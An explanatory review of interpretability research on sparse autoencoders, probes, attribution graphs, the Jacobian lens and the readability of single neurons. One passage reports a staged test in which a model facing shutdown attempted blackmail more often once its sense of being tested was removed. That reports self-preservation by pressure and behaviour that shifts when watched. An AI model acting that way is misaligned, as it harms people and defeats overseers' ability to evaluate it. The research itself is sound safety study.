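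A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that the features are right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data with known features. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% in a simpler test where all the features were equally common, so SAEs can find the true features under favourable conditions.

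### Features that split

Larger dictionaries often have more features on the same subject. In the small model, the SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while the SAE with 4,096 features had three. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. If features were fixed units of the network, larger dictionaries should add missing features without splitting those already found.

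Bricken and colleagues suggest that models contain groups of very similar features, and that a small dictionary summarises each group. The new features can also reflect real distinctions. One of the three base64 features responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed at first to follow no clear rule, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode readable text, which nobody had thought to look for.

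This makes splitting less of a problem for anyone exploring a model, but it doesn't settle which dictionary size gives the right units. The sparsity penalty can also distort the split. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "snake". The SAE can lower its penalty by leaving the general feature off for "snake" and adding the information about S to the specific one. The general feature then has an exception that doesn't reflect how the model works. David Chanin and colleagues named this problem "feature absorption" in 2024.

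### Different runs, different dictionaries

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random weights. If a feature appears in one SAE but not in another, its appearance is weak evidence that the model uses it as a unit.

Earlier results were more encouraging. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their small transformer from different random weights, and a separate SAE on each. They matched each feature in one dictionary with the most similar feature in the other. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some weaker matches may occur because the two dictionaries split the same group of features differently. But many features still had no close match, so it makes sense to trust a feature more if it appears in several runs.

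### Good scores on random networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so a good measure of learned features should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature.

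The random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the largest size. In a control, the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so words no longer had consistent representations. Scores then fell close to chance. The tests therefore detect some structure, but that structure can come from the text. Even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time it appears, and an SAE can learn a feature for that word.

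Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their small transformer. Most of the features they could interpret in the shuffled model responded to a single token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens and found the same difference. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the SAEs did find something in the trained models that was absent from the random ones, but the usual scores didn't reflect it.

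The first version of the paper, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The January 2026 revision instead faults the metrics, and states that the results don't show that SAEs fail to find meaningful features.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within 37° of a random starting direction. Restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

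However, a 37° turn still allows a lot of learning. In the activations' 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so turning one by 37° can bring it within about 53° of a useful direction. SAEs whose directions couldn't move at all scored clearly worse on editing facts, at 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. The learned directions contribute something, but much less than ordinary SAEs' high scores suggest.

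### Comparison with simple probes

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a text has a particular property. Training one requires labelled examples but no SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes work better with SAE features than with the original activations. It used 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

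Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result. SAE probes also gave no consistent benefit when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

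Probes only find what people already know to look for, whereas an SAE can reveal a feature nobody expected, like the third base64 feature. Templeton and colleagues compared features with probes built from the same few examples. They couldn't interpret the probe directions, which in most cases failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where SAE features succeeded. They compared only a few cases, however, and used very basic probes.

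Kantamneni and colleagues also explored other uses of SAEs, such as finding wrong labels and misleading patterns in datasets. SAEs looked promising at first, but improved methods without SAEs gave similar results. The researchers don't rule out benefits on other tasks, but an ordinary probe is usually the better choice for detecting a known property with labelled examples.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

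SAEs are still popular, but researchers have become much more sceptical of the evidence for them. Korznikov and colleagues call SAEs a promising tool but list a growing number of negative results. They say their paper criticises evaluation methods and is "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend comparing every new design with partly random SAEs, much as Heap and colleagues recommend comparisons with random networks. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso have developed a benchmark of more realistic artificial data, where the true features are known.

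A readable explanation was once the main evidence that an SAE had found a real feature. It is now better to treat the explanation as a hypothesis, which needs support from experiments that alter the feature and measure how the model's output changes. These experiments must also compare the SAE with simpler methods, because partly random SAEs can produce successful edits too. Transcoders may have similar problems, but Korznikov and colleagues did not test them.

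## What kinds of internal representation have been found?

Researchers have found representations of single concepts, numbers, and the state of a game board. In each case, they also changed the representation and checked whether the network's output changed to match.

### A game board in a network that saw only moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in randomly generated legal games. Each move was a label for a square, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was almost always a legal move.

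Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square on an Othello board as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Probes with two layers were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. They then altered the activations until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position. So the network uses the board state it computes from earlier moves to predict the next one.

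Linear probes, which compute only a weighted sum, were wrong more than 20% of the time. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, whereas these probes had been trained to detect whether it is black. A disc is black if it belongs to that player and black is to move, or if neither is true. This is XOR with the answers reversed, so no single weighted sum can compute it. Linear probes for "mine" and "the opponent's" were more than 99% accurate in the later layers, and changing the activations along these directions changed the predicted moves.

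### Circles, helices and curves

Some representations need more than one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. The circular order alone is weak evidence that a model uses the circle to calculate, because neighbouring days also tend to appear in similar texts. To test this, the researchers asked two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the model's representation of the starting day to another place on the circle, the answer usually changed to match.

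Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three open models represent ordinary numbers as a helix. The value along one direction increases steadily with the number, while other directions form circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 37 and 47 are both at 252°, because this circle encodes only the last digit. The steadily increasing value distinguishes them. Replacing a number's activations with the nearest fit from the helix preserved much of the model's ability to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add by combining angles, as in modular addition, but did not work out exactly how the neurons do it.

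A third shape is a curve that winds through about six dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, from October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models, as the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. To start each new line in the right place, the model has to track how many characters the current line already has, and its representations of these counts lie along the curve. If the counts lay along a straight line, neighbouring ones would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count would take up too much of the residual stream.

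Certain attention heads compare this curve with a similar one for the line width. Their query and key weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so the match is strongest when the count is slightly less than the width. Replacing the count with another from the curve changed the model's predictions of line breaks. Inserting the characters "@@" into the text could also disrupt the counting by drawing the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break.

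### How an attribution graph works

These studies each began with a property that someone had thought to look for. Attribution graphs start from a prompt instead, and show which features led to the model's answer. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers build a graph in four steps:

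1. They replace the neurons of the MLP layers with transcoder features. In their version, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. They also add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, so that the replacement gives exactly the same answer on this prompt.
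3. They calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later one. With attention fixed, only multiplication and addition lie between two features, so the effect is the sender's activation times a virtual weight.
4. They remove the features and connections that barely affect the answer, and group similar features by hand.

The graph explains one prompt. A feature that is inactive there doesn't appear, however important it may be elsewhere.

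### From Dallas to Austin

A model could complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, by getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. It could also have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" and "state" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital group then activate features that promote "Austin". A weaker connection also runs directly from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features.

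The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Texas group made "Austin" less likely. When they replaced it with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and features for the Canadian province of British Columbia gave "Victoria". The later features therefore look up the capital of whatever place the earlier ones supply. These results are much stronger evidence for two-step reasoning than the correct answer alone.

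### A rhyme chosen in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, so the model was representing possible rhymes before it wrote any of the second line, not just when it reached the last word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they also added features for "green", it wrote a different line that ended in "green". In about 70% of cases across 25 poems, the line ended with the word whose features they had added. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, so the model may not always plan, or the features may miss some of its plans.

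### Concepts shared across languages

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. This shows that some features respond to the same subject in different languages, but not that the model uses them to answer questions.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested whether a model uses the same features in different languages by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs tracing the model's computation for the three prompts shared features for smallness and for opposites, while other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the output word. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from another prompt, produced synonyms in all three languages. Replacing the features for "small" with features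 for "hot" produced words for "cold". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer.

The overlap in features between languages was greatest in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The shared features tended to connect more directly to output words in English than to those in other languages.

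### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and the cases they published are successes. They say that even in these cases the graph captures only a small part of the mechanism.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, even when that choice is the important step. The error terms are also unexplained, and they can account for much of an answer. Without these corrections, the transcoder's top prediction matches the original model's only about half the time. As prompts get longer, the graphs quickly become too large to read.

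But a successful graph can show how a model reached an answer even when the model describes the process incorrectly. The model added 36 and 59 by using one group of features to estimate the sum and another to determine that it ends in 5. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Their method, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, does not need a dictionary.

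An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the stream at a middle layer by the final matrix W_U, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works poorly in early layers, where the model represents words differently. The new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, first estimates what the remaining layers do. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. For a layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change to the stream h at position t affects the final stream at that position and every later one, then average:

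J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and over positions with t′ ≥ t

They used 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual normalisation. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token.

Suppose, for example, that the stream has two numbers and the later layers, on average, swap them. J then has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the row of W_U for "spider" is (1, 0), its J-lens vector is (0, 1). Leaving aside normalisation, an activation of (0, 2) gives "spider" a score of 2 with the J-lens and 0 with the logit lens.

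The averaging matters because one prompt's Jacobian would mix a word's general representation with its particular use in that prompt. But because of the averaging, the lens, unlike an attribution graph, can't show how the model reached its answer to a particular prompt.

### J-space

There is one J-lens vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so these vectors could combine to produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the activations that a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. In their measurements, the part of an activation that lies in J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

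In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-space contained recognisable concepts from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers were mostly the next word. When the model read a list of unrelated words, J-space contained only about six of the words read so far at any one point.

In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the rest of the activation alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

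The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% of the model's depth earlier, so the model seems to use the concept to reach the answer.

They also built representations of concepts by averaging activations, without using the J-lens, and split each into a part inside J-space and a remainder. In the table's naming task, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. A swap counted as successful if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

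| What was swapped | Success in naming task | Success in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part inside J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the two-step questions. When the researchers kept the concept's J-space values fixed, the success rate of the part outside J-space in the two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%, so most of that part's effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into J-space.

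### One concept, many uses

The same intervention can change several kinds of answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full results, which covered 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model's representation of a number doesn't match the vector for its token.

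The weights give some evidence of why one representation can have so many uses. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, whereas it amplified the output directions of individual neurons no more than random ones. Some attention heads also copied J-lens vectors between positions especially well. Removing the top 1% of these heads reduced how often the model could report an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while removing as many random heads from the same layers did not reduce it.

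Other tasks bypass J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, when the model only had to wrap lines, no counts appeared in J-space, and swapping the vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not change where the line ended. But when asked how long one line was, the model answered 46 before the swap and 65 after it. The model can evidently use its curved representation of line position without putting the count into words.

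In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while results on multiple-choice and sentiment tests hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

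### Unspoken suspicion of a test

J-space can also contain assessments that the model doesn't write down. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in J-space before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed these and related words from the activations, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

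Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is cautious about this result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. His concern is that removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, and whether it writes that it is being tested can affect what it does next. He still expects some real effect, and thinks the J-lens is useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them.

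The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, and it lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear as separate items. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter J-space, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might never appear there.

### Is it a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in people when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also point out that transformers largely lack the recurrent activity that sustains the workspace in the brain.

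Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept in the same commentary that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but are not convinced that these form one unified system. The J-lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so it is not surprising that many parts of the network respond to them, and those parts might use unrelated mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results do not show whether it does.

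Nanda's team tried to reproduce the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 short prompts to compute the lens. They also found that concepts in other languages appear as English words, and that swapping those words changes the answer. Swaps in the naming task had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects this is because his questions were too easy and used closely related pairs such as France and Paris, but the evidence for intermediate steps remains much stronger in Claude than in Qwen.

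Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and his team also found that the lens showed phrases such as "what does it mean" when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. The original paper had not reported this. Pushing the activations away from these phrases made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but removing the phrases' directions altogether had little effect. These are early results from a few hand-picked prompts.

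## Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the J-lens to look for meaning in directions across many neurons. They turned to directions largely because single neurons had seemed unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1. One of its neurons responds to both cats and the fronts of cars, and the car signal seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer.

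Single neurons looked less readable in language models. In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then estimated the neuron's activation on each token of a text from the description alone, and the description scored well if these estimates matched the real activations. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14.

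The debate that followed Cammarata's essay mixes three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others: whether a neuron has one meaning, whether a few neurons are enough for each prediction, and whether readable neurons would explain a whole model.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons group related things together and that researchers can study them directly. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability.

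In his reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that it responds to pool tables too, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

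These extra cases matter because anyone who already knows the answer can find something that two pictures have in common. A neuron for V shapes should respond to pointed things that are neither cats nor cars and ignore a blunt animal face, and this neuron seems to do both. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. So he and the original researchers agree on what activates the neuron but disagree about whether the grouping is arbitrary.

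Cammarata found more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to a particular pose, whether the object is a car, a dog or something else. Describing one of these neurons by listing objects makes it seem to have several unrelated functions. When Cammarata can't work out what a neuron responds to, he tries to describe it without naming kinds of objects.

Cammarata also rejects the claim that the network stores a car feature in the dog neurons. If it did, some later neuron would have to recover "car" from their combined activity. For example, if a car adds 1 to each of three dog neurons, a later neuron with a weight of 1 from each and a bias of −2 would be active only when all three are on. Cammarata says that nothing in InceptionV1 detects this combination. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah ever showed, and he knows of no other published example.

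### Retraining the network

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from training a new version of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If networks started to combine unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons, but they didn't.

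This experiment tests the superposition explanation directly, because it changes how much room the network has. But its results concern image classifiers with 1,000 categories, and Cammarata himself decided what counted as interpretable. A language model handles far more subjects, many of them extremely rare, and in the toy models of superposition it was rare features that shared directions.

Polysemanticity is also different from superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. The first feature adds 1 to both neurons, and the second feature adds 1 to the first neuron and subtracts 1 from the second. The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But the features' directions are at right angles, and there are no more features than neurons, so there is no superposition.

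Even if each neuron in a large transformer had a single clear job, there could still be superposition in the residual stream, where the neurons' output directions would have to overlap.

### Neurons that branch

Some neurons respond to things with no obvious common feature. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He suggested this explanation in 2021 while studying a network that handles both images and text, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least readable neurons, they too began responding to related concepts.

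Poor tools can make a neuron's activity look less coherent than it is. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to respond to unrelated things. It was often active because "boat" was about to come next, but the tool didn't show this because it only examined the text before each activation. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to base64 strings and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the base64 strings, he found words containing "pr".

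This way of explaining neurons can go too far, because people can connect almost any two things through a few intermediate steps. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is reasonable, although the two phrases look unrelated. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters in practice because someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself".

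Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, Korean text and other things, which are hard to fit into any such chain. The neuron comes from a model with only 512 neurons, so it may be a poor guide to large models. But the same researchers showed how training can favour a neuron with two unrelated meanings even without superposition, so ruling out superposition doesn't show that every grouping is meaningful.

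### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Each of Qwen3's gated neurons has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Many readers compared the 90% with the earlier 1.7%, but almost everything about the two measurements differs:

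| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Test | Does a description predict activations well? | Does the pole have one main job? |
| Tools | GPT-4 | Newer models and tools |

Counting poles instead of neurons gives a higher figure, because a neuron that responds to Korean when positive and to cooking when negative counts as two clean poles. If 10% of poles are not clean, the share of neurons with two clean poles could be between 80% and 90%, depending on how often the bad poles occur in the same neuron. Some of those neurons would still respond to two unrelated things, one for each sign.

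The tests differ even more. A neuron with one clear function can still fail the 2023 test if GPT-4 describes it poorly or predicts its activations badly. And a person can decide that a neuron has one main function without showing that any description predicts when it will be active.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Because this is the same model that produced the 1.7%, most of the increase must come from the new tools and the new definition. It is uncertain whether newer models also have cleaner neurons, since the remaining gap between 70% and 90% may partly reflect the switch from neurons to poles.

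The result also depends on how much of a neuron's weak activity is counted. Cammarata gives the example of a Donald Trump neuron that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. In small sets that he studied more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted. He warns against treating any of these scores as precise.

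### Removing the weak activations

Goodfire published a technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Another expert, called the shared expert, runs for every token.

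For each token and layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The experiment shows that, in these experts, most of the weak activity that makes neurons hard to describe has little effect on ordinary predictions, though an average over ordinary text could hide damage to a skill the model rarely uses. It doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because a different set is strongly active on each token.

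The researchers then examined what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later neurons it affected, and grouped similar cases into what they call modes. This way, they did not have to judge whether two texts were about the same thing. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that had far more effect than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

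AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A second model received the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers removed the real neuron and put in these estimates, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The test covered strong activations.
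- **Writing new text.** Models used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. A description such as "Colorado" will almost always separate a passage about Denver from a recipe or code. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test. The simulation result is more informative because it depends on the size of the activations and measures their effect on the model. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that, recovering 73% would mean undoing about 0.006.

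The new passages show that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons. But the passages can't show whether the neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron that responds strongly to one passage might also respond to unrelated ones.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, and its staff carried out both the audit and the follow-up study. The company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. But other groups have found some of the same things, one of them before Cammarata's essay.

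### Judging neurons by what they do

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, so a circuit doesn't need many more neurons than it would need features. They also built an automatic method for tracing circuits made of neurons. The research lab Transluce published the work in November 2025, and ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper as a poster in 2026.

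Earlier circuits built from neurons were too large to be useful, which was one reason researchers trained transcoders. Neurons are already part of the model, so a circuit made of them needs no dictionary and has no reconstruction error. But a small circuit can still contain neurons that no one understands. Arora and colleagues' main result is about how many units a computation needs, and it is weaker evidence about whether each unit has one meaning.

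In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked what activates it. They used the J-lens to read what the neuron adds as words. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program and published it on 23 November.

A neuron's output weights are fixed, so it can respond to several unrelated inputs and have the same effect each time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron promotes the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone who examined only the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so its output weights have to be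 read with their signs reversed.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also dealt with two other common objections to studying neurons:

- Researchers had thought that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.
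- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

A low rate of mixed outputs is encouraging for anyone reading output weights, but it rests on a looser definition of meaning than the older studies used. "John" is one word with two uses here, and later layers presumably need other information to treat those uses differently. The J-lens also shows only effects that correspond to single tokens, so it could miss a second function that changes how later neurons work without making any particular word more likely.

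### How many neurons each prediction needs

All the sparsity figures in the Goodfire study come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their MLP neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The test measured how many neurons each model needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%.

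In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is much higher:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
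| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These results are compatible with Cammarata's claim that larger networks have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Each neuron may become easier to read while the number of neurons to read for a single token rises. The 2.9% limit may exaggerate the rise slightly, because larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount.

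The post also recalculates Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and did not count its neurons. Counting those neurons raises the share of active neurons the method keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%, still well below what the dense Gemma models need.

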